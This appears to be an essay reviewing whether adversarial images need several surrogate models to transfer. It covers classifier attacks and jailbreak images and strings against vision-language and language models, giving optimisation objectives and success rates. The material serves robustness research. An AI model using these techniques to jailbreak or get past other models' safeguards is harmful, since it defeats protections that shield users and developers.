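# Are Multiple Surrogate Models Needed for Transferable Adversarial Images?

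## Surrogate models, transfer, and three versions of the claim

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, or built from scratch, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or unwanted output. The best-known examples are photographs with changes too small for a person to notice. An image classifier, which assigns one label to a whole picture, labels the original correctly but the altered copy wrongly. Making such an image is fairly easy with a copy of the model, but many models of practical interest run on a company's servers, where outsiders can only send inputs and read outputs. The usual workaround is to make the image with a different, openly available model, called a surrogate, and then try it on the hidden model, called the target. If the image also works on the target, it has transferred.

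Researchers have often optimised one image against several surrogates at once. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a current belief that several surrogates are necessary for attacks on AI models that take both pictures and text. They dispute it with UltraBreak, an attack that uses one surrogate. Whether they are right depends partly on which of at least three versions of the belief is meant.

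### Optimising pixels

A neural network computes its output from an image's pixel values through a long series of arithmetic operations. A loss function reduces that output to a single number, which is low when the output is the desired one. During training, a developer adjusts the network's parameters, called weights, to lower the loss. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and changes the image.

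To do this, the attacker first picks a target output, which determines the loss. The attacker then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The gradient has one number for each pixel and colour channel, which is how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. The attacker moves each value a small step against its gradient, recomputes the gradient at the new image, and repeats. This is gradient descent, the same method used to train the networks.

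If the image must still look like the original, there is also a budget. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review of more than a hundred transfer attacks, write the problem as a search for the image with the highest loss on the correct label among all images within a distance ε of the original. In their benchmark no colour value may move by more than 16 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and after every update the attacker clips back any value that has strayed further. An attack of this kind is untargeted, since any mistake will do. In a targeted attack the attacker names the wrong label in advance, which is harder. ("Targeted" refers to the label here and has nothing to do with the target model.)

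All of this needs the gradient, and computing it by working backwards through every layer requires the network's weights. An attacker who has the weights has white-box access. A black-box attacker, who lacks them, can either query the target model many times and infer from the returned scores or labels which changes help, or craft the image entirely on a surrogate model. These are roughly the only two options. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) assumes the strictest case, in which the attacker cannot query the target at all and instead trains a surrogate on data resembling the target's training data. Attackers of today's multimodal models can usually skip this training, because many open models are free to download.

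### What an image can do to a vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM), also called a multimodal large language model, takes images and text as input and answers in text. The common open designs have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers). A connector, often a small neural network, converts these into vectors that the language model can take as input. The language model then processes them together with the user's text and produces the answer piece by piece. In LLaVA, a widely used open VLM, the encoder is CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. The connector is a projection layer, and the language model is Vicuna.

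The parts are interchangeable. For *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) made 18 new VLMs by pairing each of six language models with each of three choices of encoder. Two VLMs can therefore share an encoder and differ in everything else, which makes it hard to say in general how similar a surrogate is to a target model. An attacker with the weights of all three parts can backpropagate from the wording of the answer to the pixels. An attacker can also use an encoder alone as the surrogate.

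Attacks on VLMs come in two kinds, and results for one need not hold for the other. A recognition attack, which descends directly from the attack on classifiers, slightly alters an image so that the model misreports what it shows, such as calling a dog a ship. An image jailbreak makes the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. There is often no limit on how much a jailbreak image can be altered, since it doesn't have to pass for an ordinary photograph, and Schaeffer and colleagues started some of theirs from random noise. Jailbreaking is plausibly harder. A recognition attack succeeds once the encoder's vectors describe the wrong thing, whereas a jailbreak's effect has to survive the connector and change whether the language model refuses.

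A jailbreak image is universal if it works with many different requests, and it transfers if it works on a model that was not used to optimise it. An image can have one property without the other. It might jailbreak one VLM for almost any request but have no effect on another. Conversely, Cui and colleagues point to images that people compose by hand to disguise one particular request. These are not specific to any model, but each new request needs a new image.

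### What a success rate measures

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trials that a stated judge counts as successful. For a classifier, judging success only requires comparing labels. Wang and colleagues report the share of adversarial images whose predicted label differs from the true one. By this measure, a model that mislabels a tenth of the unaltered photographs has an ASR of about 10% before any attack. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) avoided this problem by testing only on 100 images that all five of its classifiers labelled correctly.

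Scoring a jailbreak requires deciding whether the model's answer amounts to compliance. The simplest method checks whether the answer opens with a stock refusal phrase and counts everything else as a success. Schaeffer and colleagues object that this method counts an image as a jailbreak even when it only makes the model produce nonsense. They required positive evidence that an answer was both harmful and useful to the person asking, and used another language model to grade answers by that standard.

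Judges that look for actual harm can still produce quite different numbers. Cui and colleagues used two judges to score one attack on the same set of requests. For the target model GLM-4.1V, a yes-or-no judge counted 30% of the answers as successes, while a graded judge, which rates how specific and convincing an answer is, gave an average of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. These figures are consistent with each other, but if one paper reports the first kind for an ensemble and another reports the second kind for a single surrogate, readers can learn very little about surrogates from the comparison.

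An ASR also doesn't account for how often the model would have complied without the attack. In the same experiments, LLaVA-v1.6 complied with 80% of one set of harmful requests and 21% of another under no attack. A text-only control, which sends the same text prompt as the attack but without the optimised image, measures this baseline. Only the difference between the ASR and the baseline can be attributed to the image. Small differences are weak evidence, since Schaeffer and colleagues saw rates move by about ten points in either direction just from the randomness in how VLMs generate text.

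### The ensemble objective

Write L(M, x) for the loss of image x on model M, added up over all the requests that the attacker uses in the optimisation. An ensemble attack on N surrogates looks for the one image x that minimises

L(M₁, x) + L(M₂, x) + … + L(M_N, x).

With N = 1, only the first term is left, which gives the single-surrogate attack. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so at each step the attacker computes one gradient per surrogate and moves the pixels against their sum. The formula does not include the target model, so the attacker hopes that an image with a low loss on the N surrogates will also have a low loss on the target.

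Schaeffer and colleagues use exactly this form, with the loss defined as the negative logarithm of the probability that a VLM gives to a chosen answer. In the original version, Liu and colleagues average the surrogates' probabilities first and then take the negative logarithm. If two surrogates give the attacker's label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Calculating each surrogate's loss separately and then averaging gives 1.20, because the logarithm heavily penalises the low probability. An image can therefore score fairly well under the older form while failing on one surrogate, and some of Liu and colleagues' targeted images did fail on surrogates used to make them.

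### Three claims

Liu and colleagues offered a hypothesis as their reason for using ensembles: an image that fools several models is more likely to fool a further one. That is a modest statement about likelihood, and it is weaker than the belief that UltraBreak challenges. A tester who runs a large ensemble attack, sees it fail, and concludes that the target model is safe relies on yet another statement. The three are:

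- Several surrogates are necessary. No single-surrogate attack transfers, so one clear counterexample refutes the claim.
- More surrogates help. With everything else equal, adding surrogates raises the success rate on the target model. Testing this takes the same attack at several values of N.
- Enough surrogates suffice. A large ensemble that fails to transfer counts against this, although a defender of the claim can always reply that the ensemble was too small or too uniform.

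These claims can be true or false independently. If one surrogate works and five work better, more surrogates help but are not necessary. If success rises from 2% to 6% as surrogates are added and then levels off, more surrogates help but are not sufficient. Each claim also depends on the kind of attack, the target models, and the success rate that counts as transfer, so settling a claim for image misclassification does not by itself settle it for jailbreaks.

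*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides a theory behind the second claim. It treats surrogates as a sample from a population of models and defines an image's transferability error as the gap between its average loss over that population and the average loss of the best possible adversarial image. The paper proves an upper bound on this error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N as N grows and is looser when the surrogates depend on one another. In its experiments with small networks, success against a separately trained classifier rose as the ensemble grew to 18 models.

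I would not stretch the theorem to the other two claims.

An upper limit on error that falls with N doesn't support the claim that multiple surrogates are necessary, because the error could already be small at N = 1. The main version of the theorem also assumes that the target model comes from the same population as the surrogates, which may not be true of a hidden commercial model.

### Overfitting to a surrogate: an illustration

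The usual explanation for failed transfer is overfitting. A model overfits when it learns accidental patterns in its training data that do not recur in new data. In an attack, the image is fitted to the surrogate much as a model is fitted to its training data, so the optimisation exploits quirks of the surrogate that other networks lack.

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose each model's gradient at a given image is the sum of a shared part, which is the same for all models and has squared length 1, and a private part, which is specific to that model and has squared length 9. Suppose also that the private parts are independent of one another and of the shared part. Images have so many dimensions that independent directions are almost exactly at right angles, so the squared lengths add, and each gradient has a squared length of about 10.

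Demontis and colleagues show that a small step of fixed length along the surrogate's gradient changes the target model's loss by approximately the step's length, times the length of the target model's gradient, times the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The cosine measures how well the gradients align. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A white-box attacker steps along the target model's own gradient and gets a cosine of 1, so the cosine is the share of the white-box effect that transfers.

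Now average the gradients of N surrogates. The shared part survives whole. The private parts point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, leaving a squared length of 9/N. Only the shared part overlaps with the target model's gradient, so the alignment is

1 / (√(1 + 9/N) × √10).

That is 0.10 for one surrogate, 0.18 for four and 0.22 for nine. Each added surrogate helps less, and the value never exceeds 0.32 because the target model has a component that no surrogate shares. In this toy setting, no number of surrogates is equivalent to white-box access.

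Multiple surrogates are not necessary either. If an attacker keeps a single surrogate but shrinks its private part ninefold, from squared length 9 to 1, the alignment is 1/(√2 × √10), or 0.22, the same as with nine surrogates. There is some evidence that real attackers can do this. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) averaged one surrogate's gradient over many copies of an image, each with different random noise. The cosine between this average and the target model's gradient rose as they added copies. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) instead proposes stopping the surrogate's training early, on the view that its gradients then stay closer to those of other models.

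The independence assumption does a lot of work here. Suppose that 6 of the 9 units of private squared length are common to all the surrogates but absent from the target model, as might happen if the surrogates all belong to one family. Averaging cannot cancel what they have in common:

| Surrogates | Alignment, private parts independent | Alignment, two thirds of the private part in common |
| --- | --- | --- |
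| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| No limit | 0.32 | 0.12 |

If the surrogates all have the same private part, the alignment stays at 0.10 for any N. If the target model belongs to the same family as the surrogates, the common part helps the attacker. In the two-thirds case, the alignment is then 0.70 with one surrogate and 0.82 with nine. The same ensemble can therefore look excellent or nearly useless depending on which target model the researcher picks.

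Real surrogates are unlikely to be independent. Yao and colleagues do not assume independence because surrogates usually learn similar tasks from similar data. The experiments in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) are consistent with this. Four classifiers from different families generally gave better transfer than four from one family, and the gains slowed once the pool passed about 20 surrogates.

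Measured alignments are lower than those in the example. Liu and colleagues found average cosines of only 0.01 to 0.04 between the gradients of different classifiers, yet many of their untargeted images transferred. The cosine at the starting image therefore cannot fully explain transfer. It describes one small step, while a real attack takes many and may end some distance away. It also cannot explain why transfer differs by direction, because the cosine is the same whichever model is the surrogate. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, images optimised against DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 about 59% of the time, while those optimised against VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 less than 20% of the time. According to Demontis and colleagues, transfer also depends on the size of the target model's gradient and on how much the surrogate's loss varies with the particular data used to train it, both of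 which can differ with direction.

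## Image classifiers: where the case for several surrogates began

Liu and colleagues' 2016 paper, which Wang and colleagues credit with the first ensemble attack, still has one of the simplest comparisons of one surrogate with several. Liu and colleagues used five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Three were ResNets of different depths (ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152). The other two, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, have different designs. The researchers optimised images against one network and tested them on the other four, then optimised images against four networks and tested them on the fifth.

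They did this for both untargeted and targeted attacks. For the targeted attacks, they picked each wrong label by hand so that its meaning was far from that of the true label (for example, "sea lion" for a photograph of a pug).

### One surrogate against four

| Attack | Surrogates | Success on the target model | Average change per colour value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untargeted | 1 | 61–95% | about 23 |
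| Untargeted | 4 | 94–100% | about 17 |
| Targeted | 1 | 0–4% | about 23 |
| Targeted, larger changes | 1 | 0–5% | about 31 |
| Targeted | 4 | 11–46% | about 30 |

The ranges cover every pairing of surrogates and target model. The last column is a root mean square on a scale from 0 to 255.

For untargeted attacks, one surrogate was already enough for most images. The weakest pairing, from GoogLeNet to ResNet-152, succeeded 61% of the time, and the strongest, from VGG-16 to GoogLeNet, 95%. (The paper's text gives a maximum of 88%, but its table shows 95%.) Random noise of about the same size caused errors on only 14–33% of images, so the optimisation accounted for most of the success. But the attacks needed large changes, and single-surrogate success fell to 0–16% when Liu and colleagues kept the average change below 2. An average change of 23 would also exceed the limit in most later experiments,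 which let no colour value move by more than about 16.

The targeted results are much better evidence for ensembles. With one surrogate, the chosen label almost never carried over to another network, and larger changes to the image didn't help. With four surrogates, it carried over for 11% of images on GoogLeNet, 24% on VGG-16 and 38–46% on the ResNets. The ResNet rates may be higher partly because the ensemble used to attack each ResNet included the other two. Similarity alone doesn't explain those rates, though, because images optimised against a single ResNet were given the chosen label by another ResNet at most 5% of the time.

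The optimiser mattered as well. When Liu and colleagues used a fast method that takes one large step along the gradient instead of 100 smaller ones, targeted images from four surrogates transferred no better than those from one.

These data support the claim that more surrogates help. They refute the claim that untargeted attacks need several surrogates, but are consistent with that claim for targeted attacks, at least with the methods of 2016. Four surrogates were nearly enough for untargeted attacks but far from enough for targeted ones. The comparison includes only two ensemble sizes, and the effect of other sizes was not examined until later work on image encoders.

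Liu and colleagues also sent images to Clarifai.com, a commercial classification service, without knowing its model or training data. Clarifai gave labels unrelated to the true one to 57% of the targeted images made with VGG-16 alone and 76% of those made with four surrogates. It gave labels close to the target label less often, to 2% and 18% of the images, respectively. The exact gap is uncertain because the researchers judged closeness by eye and the four-surrogate images contained larger changes. Still, the commercial system mislabeled most of the images made with a single open model from 2014.

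### Momentum

The next advances came from better optimisation. Earlier researchers had noticed that optimising an image harder could make it transfer worse. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) reproduced this with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and Inception-v4 as the target model. A single large step fooled the surrogate on 72.3% of images and the target on 28.2%. Ten small steps fooled the surrogate every time but the target on only 22.8%, which is consistent with overfitting to the surrogate.

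Their remedy was momentum. At each iteration the attacker computes the gradient, rescales it to a standard size and adds it to a running total of the earlier gradients. It then changes each pixel according to the sign of that total rather than of the latest gradient. Directions that recur build up in the total, while those that keep reversing cancel out. Momentum raised success on Inception-v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%, still with one surrogate.

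Dong and colleagues found that successive steps pointed in more similar directions, and they suggest that steadier steps help the image escape from regions where it fools only the surrogate. They also offer the explanation that steadier steps move the image further from the original within the same limit per pixel. Their experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

The same paper also reports attacks that use ensembles of three surrogates, with and without momentum. The table below compares them with the best single surrogate for each target model. All attacks are untargeted.

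| Target model | One surrogate, no momentum | One surrogate, momentum | Three surrogates, no momentum | Three surrogates, momentum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception-v3 | 37.8% | 69.8% | 72.1% | 87.9% |
| Inception-v4 | 22.8% | 62.1% | 61.0% | 81.2% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 24.7% | 54.9% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 22.8% | 50.6% | 43.5% | 69.6% |

Adding momentum to one surrogate helped about as much as adding two more surrogates without it. The comparison somewhat favours the single surrogate because it uses the best one, which an attacker would not know in advance. Doing both gained 18 to 22 points over one surrogate with momentum, so the extra surrogates were still useful.

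Dong and colleagues explain this pattern by the analogy with training a model: more data reduces overfitting, but so does a better training method.

### Random resizing

Data augmentation, training on randomly altered copies of the data, is another standard cure for overfitting. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) applied it to attacks in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*. At each iteration, with a set probability, they resize the image by a random amount, pad it with zeros at random positions, and compute the gradient through this transformed copy. The attacker updates the original image, so over many iterations the changes have to work at many sizes and positions. A pattern that exploits the surrogate's response to one exact arrangement of pixels is unlikely to keep working under these transformations.

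With ResNet-152 as the only surrogate and Inception-v3 as the target model, an ordinary iterative attack succeeded on 20.8% of images. Random resizing raised this to 53.8%, momentum to 50.1%, and the two together to 78.9%. An ensemble of six surrogates reached 43.7% with neither technique and 80.7% with both. For this target model, the five additional surrogates added only 1.8 percentage points when both techniques were used.

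Using six surrogates helped more against other target models. The best single surrogate fooled ResNet-152 on 57.4% of images, compared with 70.9% for six. The gap was widest for an adversarially trained version of Inception-ResNet-v2, one trained on adversarial images with their correct labels. One surrogate fooled it on 19.0% of images, and six fooled it on 39.4%.

Similarity to the target model may explain some of the gain in that last comparison, because the six surrogates included two other adversarially trained networks, whereas each surrogate used alone had ordinary training. More iterations would probably not have changed the ensemble's figure. Xie and colleagues found that they raised its success on ordinarily trained target models but not on adversarially trained ones.

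*The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that resizing stops helping when the surrogate is itself robust to adversarial images, and that resizing then causes most of the harm to transfer.

### Reaching a chosen label

Targeted attacks took longer to improve, partly because of the loss. A classifier computes a raw score for each label, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The usual cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the chosen label's probability p, and its slope with respect to that label's logit has size 1 − p, which falls from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.01 at p = 0.99. Once the surrogate is confident in the wrong label, an attack that does not rescale its gradients makes almost no further progress, even though the image may still be far from fooling any other network.

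The Logit attack, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2021, avoids this by maximising the chosen label's logit directly. That slope is always 1, so the optimisation can keep making progress after the surrogate predicts the chosen label. Wang and colleagues describe the attack as running for 300 iterations, 30 times as many as their untargeted attacks. In their benchmark, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it made three other convolutional networks, the older type of image classifier that includes ResNets, predict the chosen label on 16.7–22.8% of images. For four vision transformers, a newer design, the range was 2.4–24.7%. Liu and colleagues had reached at most 5% with one surrogate and much larger changes to the image.

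Researchers have since improved more than the loss. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) reports a cross-entropy attack from ResNet-50 that succeeded against DenseNet-121 44.9% of the time, VGG-16 30.5% and Inception-v3 3.9%. Optimising the finished image further raised these rates to 66.3%, 60.2% and 13.6%. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) also optimises a random crop of the image towards the same label, which added six points on average to another strong attack from ResNet-50. Success still varies so much between target models that it is hard to state a single "transfer rate" for one surrogate.

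Large ensembles do not guarantee targeted transfer either. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, point out that an image that fools every surrogate may still fail on an unseen model. They query the target model and use its responses to reweight the surrogates. With 20 surrogates and about three queries per image, this gave over 90% targeted success. Part of this success comes from the target model's feedback, which a pure transfer attack does not have.

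### Several models from one

Other researchers accepted that ensembles work better and tried to produce the members with less computation. Because acquiring a family of diverse models takes a great deal of computation, Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks*, make "ghost" networks by randomly disturbing one surrogate while it processes the image. Dropout sets some of the network's internal values to zero, and random changes to the skip connections alter how strongly each block's input bypasses that block. Each random draw gives a slightly different network, with no additional training.

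Two later methods change the weights themselves. Large Geometric Vicinity (LGV) keeps training the surrogate at a high learning rate, so that its weights move around instead of settling, and saves copies along the way. The attack then uses these copies one at a time in random order. More Bayesian Attack (MBA) fine-tunes the surrogate once to estimate a probability distribution over plausible weights. It then draws several sets of weights from this distribution and maximises the average loss across them.

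These are ensemble attacks by the formula for the ensemble objective, since the image has to work on several different functions. But all the members come from one downloaded model, so they count as one surrogate if the question is whether an attacker must find several suitable open models. This is clearest for Ghost Networks, which needs only the original weights. LGV and MBA also need training data and computing power for more training, though they still require less than training several networks from scratch.

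It is more useful to count only independently obtained models as surrogates and to report the number of variants separately. A classifier that first resizes its input at random is mathematically a different function from the original classifier. If every such variant counted as a separate surrogate, Xie and colleagues' attack would also be an ensemble attack, as would almost every method that improves transfer from one model by averaging gradients. The claim that several surrogates are necessary would then hold only because the definition counts its counterexamples as ensemble attacks.

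### Common settings in 2026

Each of these papers used its own networks, images and baselines, so comparing figures between them is risky. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests the attacks on the same 1,000 images, with the same limit on changes to the images. Single-surrogate attacks mostly use ResNet-50, while the plain ensemble uses four convolutional networks: ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3.

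The benchmark's overall averages give an unfair comparison of the two groups because they include success on the surrogates themselves, which account for one of the 13 models for a typical single-surrogate attack and four for the ensemble. The table below therefore covers only four vision transformers, which none of the listed attacks used as surrogates. All figures are for untargeted attacks.

| Attack | Models obtained | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
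| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain iteration | 1 | 7.5% | 11.7% | 14.4% | 15.7% |
| Momentum | 1 | 14.5% | 22.5% | 26.2% | 28.1% |
| Momentum and random resizing | 1 | 27.5% | 39.7% | 49.5% | 45.3% |
| OPS | 1 | 90.6% | 95.3% | 97.1% | 96.3% |
| Ghost Networks | probably 1 | 18.2% | 29.3% | 41.5% | 9.9% |
| LGV | probably 1 | 28.0% | 35.8% | 58.8% | 55.9% |
| MBA | probably 1 | 53.7% | 60.7% | 87.3% | 82.1% |
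| Momentum, plain ensemble | 4 | 32.2% | 52.6% | 67.5% | 65.3% |

It seems likely that Ghost Networks and LGV started from ResNet-50 alone, although Wang and colleagues list four surrogates for all their ensemble methods. Ghost Networks fooled Inception-v3, supposedly one of its own surrogates, on only 51.6% of images, while the plain ensemble fooled it on 99.5%. The LGV figures have a similar gap. MBA fooled all four networks on at least 96.5% of images, so it is less clear whether it also started from ResNet-50 alone.

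The momentum row and the plain ensemble row come closest here to a controlled test of whether more surrogates help. Both use the same basic attack, and success on every transformer more than doubled when the number of surrogates rose from one to four. Some of this gain may come from which networks were added rather than how many.

OPS shows that several surrogates are not necessary, at least for untargeted attacks on classifiers. It combines random transformations of the image with random perturbations and uses the gradients from many such samples. With ResNet-50 as its only surrogate, it beat the plain ensemble by 30 to 58 points on these four target models. Among the attacks that refine the gradient or transform the input, 18 single-surrogate methods did better than the plain ensemble on all four transformers.

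The methods in this comparison use different amounts of computation. Many of the strong single-surrogate methods compute several gradients per iteration, as an ensemble does, and Wang and colleagues recommend that future papers report the computation involved. Attackers using a single surrogate avoid having to find more models, but they may save little computing time.

More elaborate ways of weighting the surrogates did not close the gap. In Wang and colleagues' figures for the four transformers, three such methods gained at most 3.4 points over the plain ensemble on any one model, and a fourth did worse on all of them. These results give little support to their conclusion that adaptive weights and related refinements outperform plain averaging.

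Xie and colleagues' ensemble has also lost its advantage against defended networks. Against a defence that removes noise from the image before classifying it, momentum from one surrogate scored 17.9%, the plain ensemble 63.0% and OPS 98.1%. Against an adversarially trained network, the three scored 40.6%, 43.4% and 60.9%. Plain iteration scored 39.7% there, so the network's ordinary errors on unaltered photographs probably account for much of each figure.

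The reversal is even larger for targeted attacks, where Liu and colleagues had the strongest case for ensembles. The plain ensemble produced the chosen label on less than 1% of images for each of the four transformers. Learn to Transform, a single-surrogate method that searches for a good combination of image transformations at each iteration, succeeded on 41.5% of images for ViT, 75.3% for PiT, 93.6% for Visformer and 84.3% for Swin. The plain ensemble lacks those transformations, so the gap mainly reflects progress in technique since 2016.

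Wang and colleagues did not test combinations of methods from different categories, so the benchmark has no result for OPS or Learn to Transform with four surrogates. More surrogates could add little to an untargeted attack that already succeeds more than 90% of the time, but they might well help targeted attacks on ViT, where the best single-surrogate method still fails on more than half the images.

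## The first image jailbreaks and the three-surrogate attack of 2024

The method of attacking several surrogates at once came to VLMs from research on text-only language models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) searched for text that, when appended to a harmful request, makes a model comply. Two of the first teams to test whether image attacks transfer between VLMs based their approach on this work.

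### Adversarial strings

Text cannot change in small steps as pixels can, because a language model processes it as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary. Zou and colleagues therefore use the gradient only to find promising replacements for the tokens in the string. They compute the exact loss for a random sample of these replacements, keep the one with the lowest loss, and repeat. They define the loss to be low when the model is likely to begin its answer by agreeing to the request, because a model that has started to comply tends to continue. To make a string universal and transferable, they combine the losses for 25 requests and several models.

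They made two strings with Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, two sizes of the same open model, and a third with both Vicuna models and two Guanaco models. They then tested the strings on commercial models with 388 other requests.

| What followed the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| An instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
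| String from two surrogates (better of two) | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| String from four surrogates | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four strings | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The strings clearly transferred to every model except Claude 2. But in the highest figures, a request counts as a success if any of the three strings above works, or a fourth that joins them. Zou and colleagues call this an "ensemble", although the term here refers to multiple attempts, not multiple surrogates.

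Going from two surrogates to four raised success on four of the target models and lowered it on GPT-4. This is some evidence that more surrogates help, but it rests on only three strings. None of them was optimised on a single surrogate, so the table cannot show whether several are necessary. Zou and colleagues report, however, that strings optimised on Vicuna-7B alone nearly always worked on larger Vicuna models. They also suggest that transfer to the GPT models was high because Vicuna's training data came from ChatGPT. If so, the choice of surrogate may matter as much as the number. As with image classifiers, too much optimisation reduced transfer, which rose during the first half of the four-surrogate run and then declined.

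Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, dispute that such strings transfer consistently. An earlier version was titled *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. The earlier text results were therefore less secure than their headline figures suggested.

### Toxic text from one surrogate

Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, made some of the first universal image jailbreaks. They optimised each image, without any accompanying request, to make a single VLM likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences. The images also made the model comply with requests on other subjects. On MiniGPT-4, for example, the least constrained image raised compliance with requests about violence and crime from 50% to 84%.

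In their transfer test, they instead gave the target model 1,225 text openings that tend to provoke toxic continuations and used an automatic classifier to count how many of its continuations were toxic. A model can write a toxic continuation without complying with a harmful request, so the test provides only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

Qi and colleagues made four images with each surrogate, three with different limits on the changes and one with no limit. Their main table gives the result for only the most successful image for each pair of models, but an appendix gives the results for all four. The last column below averages those four results.

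| Surrogate | Target model | Harmless image | Best of four images | Mean of four images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | 34.2% | 57.5% | 55.0% |
| InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 | 34.8% | 52.4% | 45.1% |
| LLaVA | InstructBLIP | 34.2% | 46.5% | 37.5% |
| LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 | 34.8% | 44.8% | 34.2% |
| InstructBLIP | LLaVA | 9.2% | 20.6% | 11.5% |
| MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | 9.2% | 17.9% | 12.1% |

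Qi and colleagues write that toxicity consistently increased on the target models. This is true of the best images, but on average most of the increase disappears when LLaVA is the surrogate or the target. Three of the four images optimized on LLaVA made MiniGPT-4 slightly less toxic than a harmless image did. An attacker who cannot test images on the target model would not know which of the four to use.

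Transfer between MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP was much more reliable. Both use Vicuna as the language model and, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, the same type of vision encoder. The version of LLaVA that Qi and colleagues tested uses Llama 2 and a different encoder. So one surrogate was enough for a sizeable effect on a closely related model, at least by this measure.

### A fixed sentence from two surrogates

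Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, made images that control a VLM's output in several ways, including by jailbreaking it. Their best jailbreak images, made with access to LLaVA's weights, succeeded on 92% of test requests, against 4% for an ordinary photograph of the Eiffel Tower. *Image Hijacks* reports no transfer test for these jailbreaks. Its main transfer experiment used a different attack, which makes the model answer every question with one fixed sentence. An answer counted as a success only if it matched that sentence exactly.

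Images optimised on LLaVA never succeeded on another VLM, BLIP-2, and images optimised on BLIP-2 never succeeded on LLaVA. Bailey and colleagues then optimised one image against the summed losses of LLaVA and InstructBLIP. The image made LLaVA output the target sentence 99.8% of the time and InstructBLIP 80.6% of the time, but the rate on BLIP-2 was still 0%. They had chosen the run with the lowest loss on BLIP-2, which should have favoured transfer.

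The loss on BLIP-2 did fall, from about 5 to between 3 and 4. If this is the average loss per token, the typical probability of each correct token rose from about 0.7% to between 2% and 5%. The image therefore pushed BLIP-2 slightly towards the target sentence, but an exact match requires every token to be correct. A looser test, such as whether the model complies at all, might have detected a partial effect.

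Bailey and colleagues took the falling loss as a sign that larger ensembles might transfer, and encouraged others to try them. Their result shows only that two surrogates were not enough for a demanding attack on one target model.

### Where the claim of necessity came from

Cui and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues and Bailey and colleagues for the belief that effective transfer requires several surrogates, but neither group makes that claim. Qi and colleagues did not test an ensemble. They present their single-surrogate results as evidence that attacks do transfer, and they warn that people could use open models to attack proprietary ones. Bailey and colleagues come closer, since they tried an ensemble after single surrogates had failed. The ensemble failed too, and they suggest trying more surrogates without claiming that one can never be enough.

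A reader could still form the belief from these papers, because both found weak or no transfer from one surrogate in most of their pairings, and the best-known successful text attack had used several. The reader could also dismiss the partial transfer that Qi and colleagues found as not "effective". The belief is therefore a plausible inference from a few early experiments, but none of them compared one surrogate with several and found that only the ensemble transferred.

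### Three versions of MiniGPT-4

The first apparent success with an ensemble came in 2024. Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*, optimised one image against three versions of MiniGPT-4. For each surrogate k and each of 25 harmful requests qᵢ, they chose an answer aᵢ that begins by agreeing to the request. They then looked for the image x that maximises

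Σₖ Σᵢ log pₖ(aᵢ | qᵢ, x),

where pₖ is the probability that surrogate k gives to the answer. This is the ensemble objective with N = 3. The image could take any pixel values.

Niu and colleagues tested the images with 100 other requests on four target models: mPLUG-Owl2, LLaVA, MiniGPT-v2 and InstructBLIP. They sorted successful answers into three types. Type I answers give harmful content in direct response to the request. Type II answers partly address the request and partly describe the image, while Type III answers mostly repeat or rephrase the request. For mPLUG-Owl2 and LLaVA, all successful answers were Type I.

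| Images and surrogates | mPLUG-Owl2 | LLaVA | MiniGPT-v2 | InstructBLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One image, two surrogates | 49% | 24% | 34% | 23% |
| One image, three surrogates | 55% | 25% | 41% | 24% |
| Two images, three surrogates | 59% | 28% | 59% | 33% |
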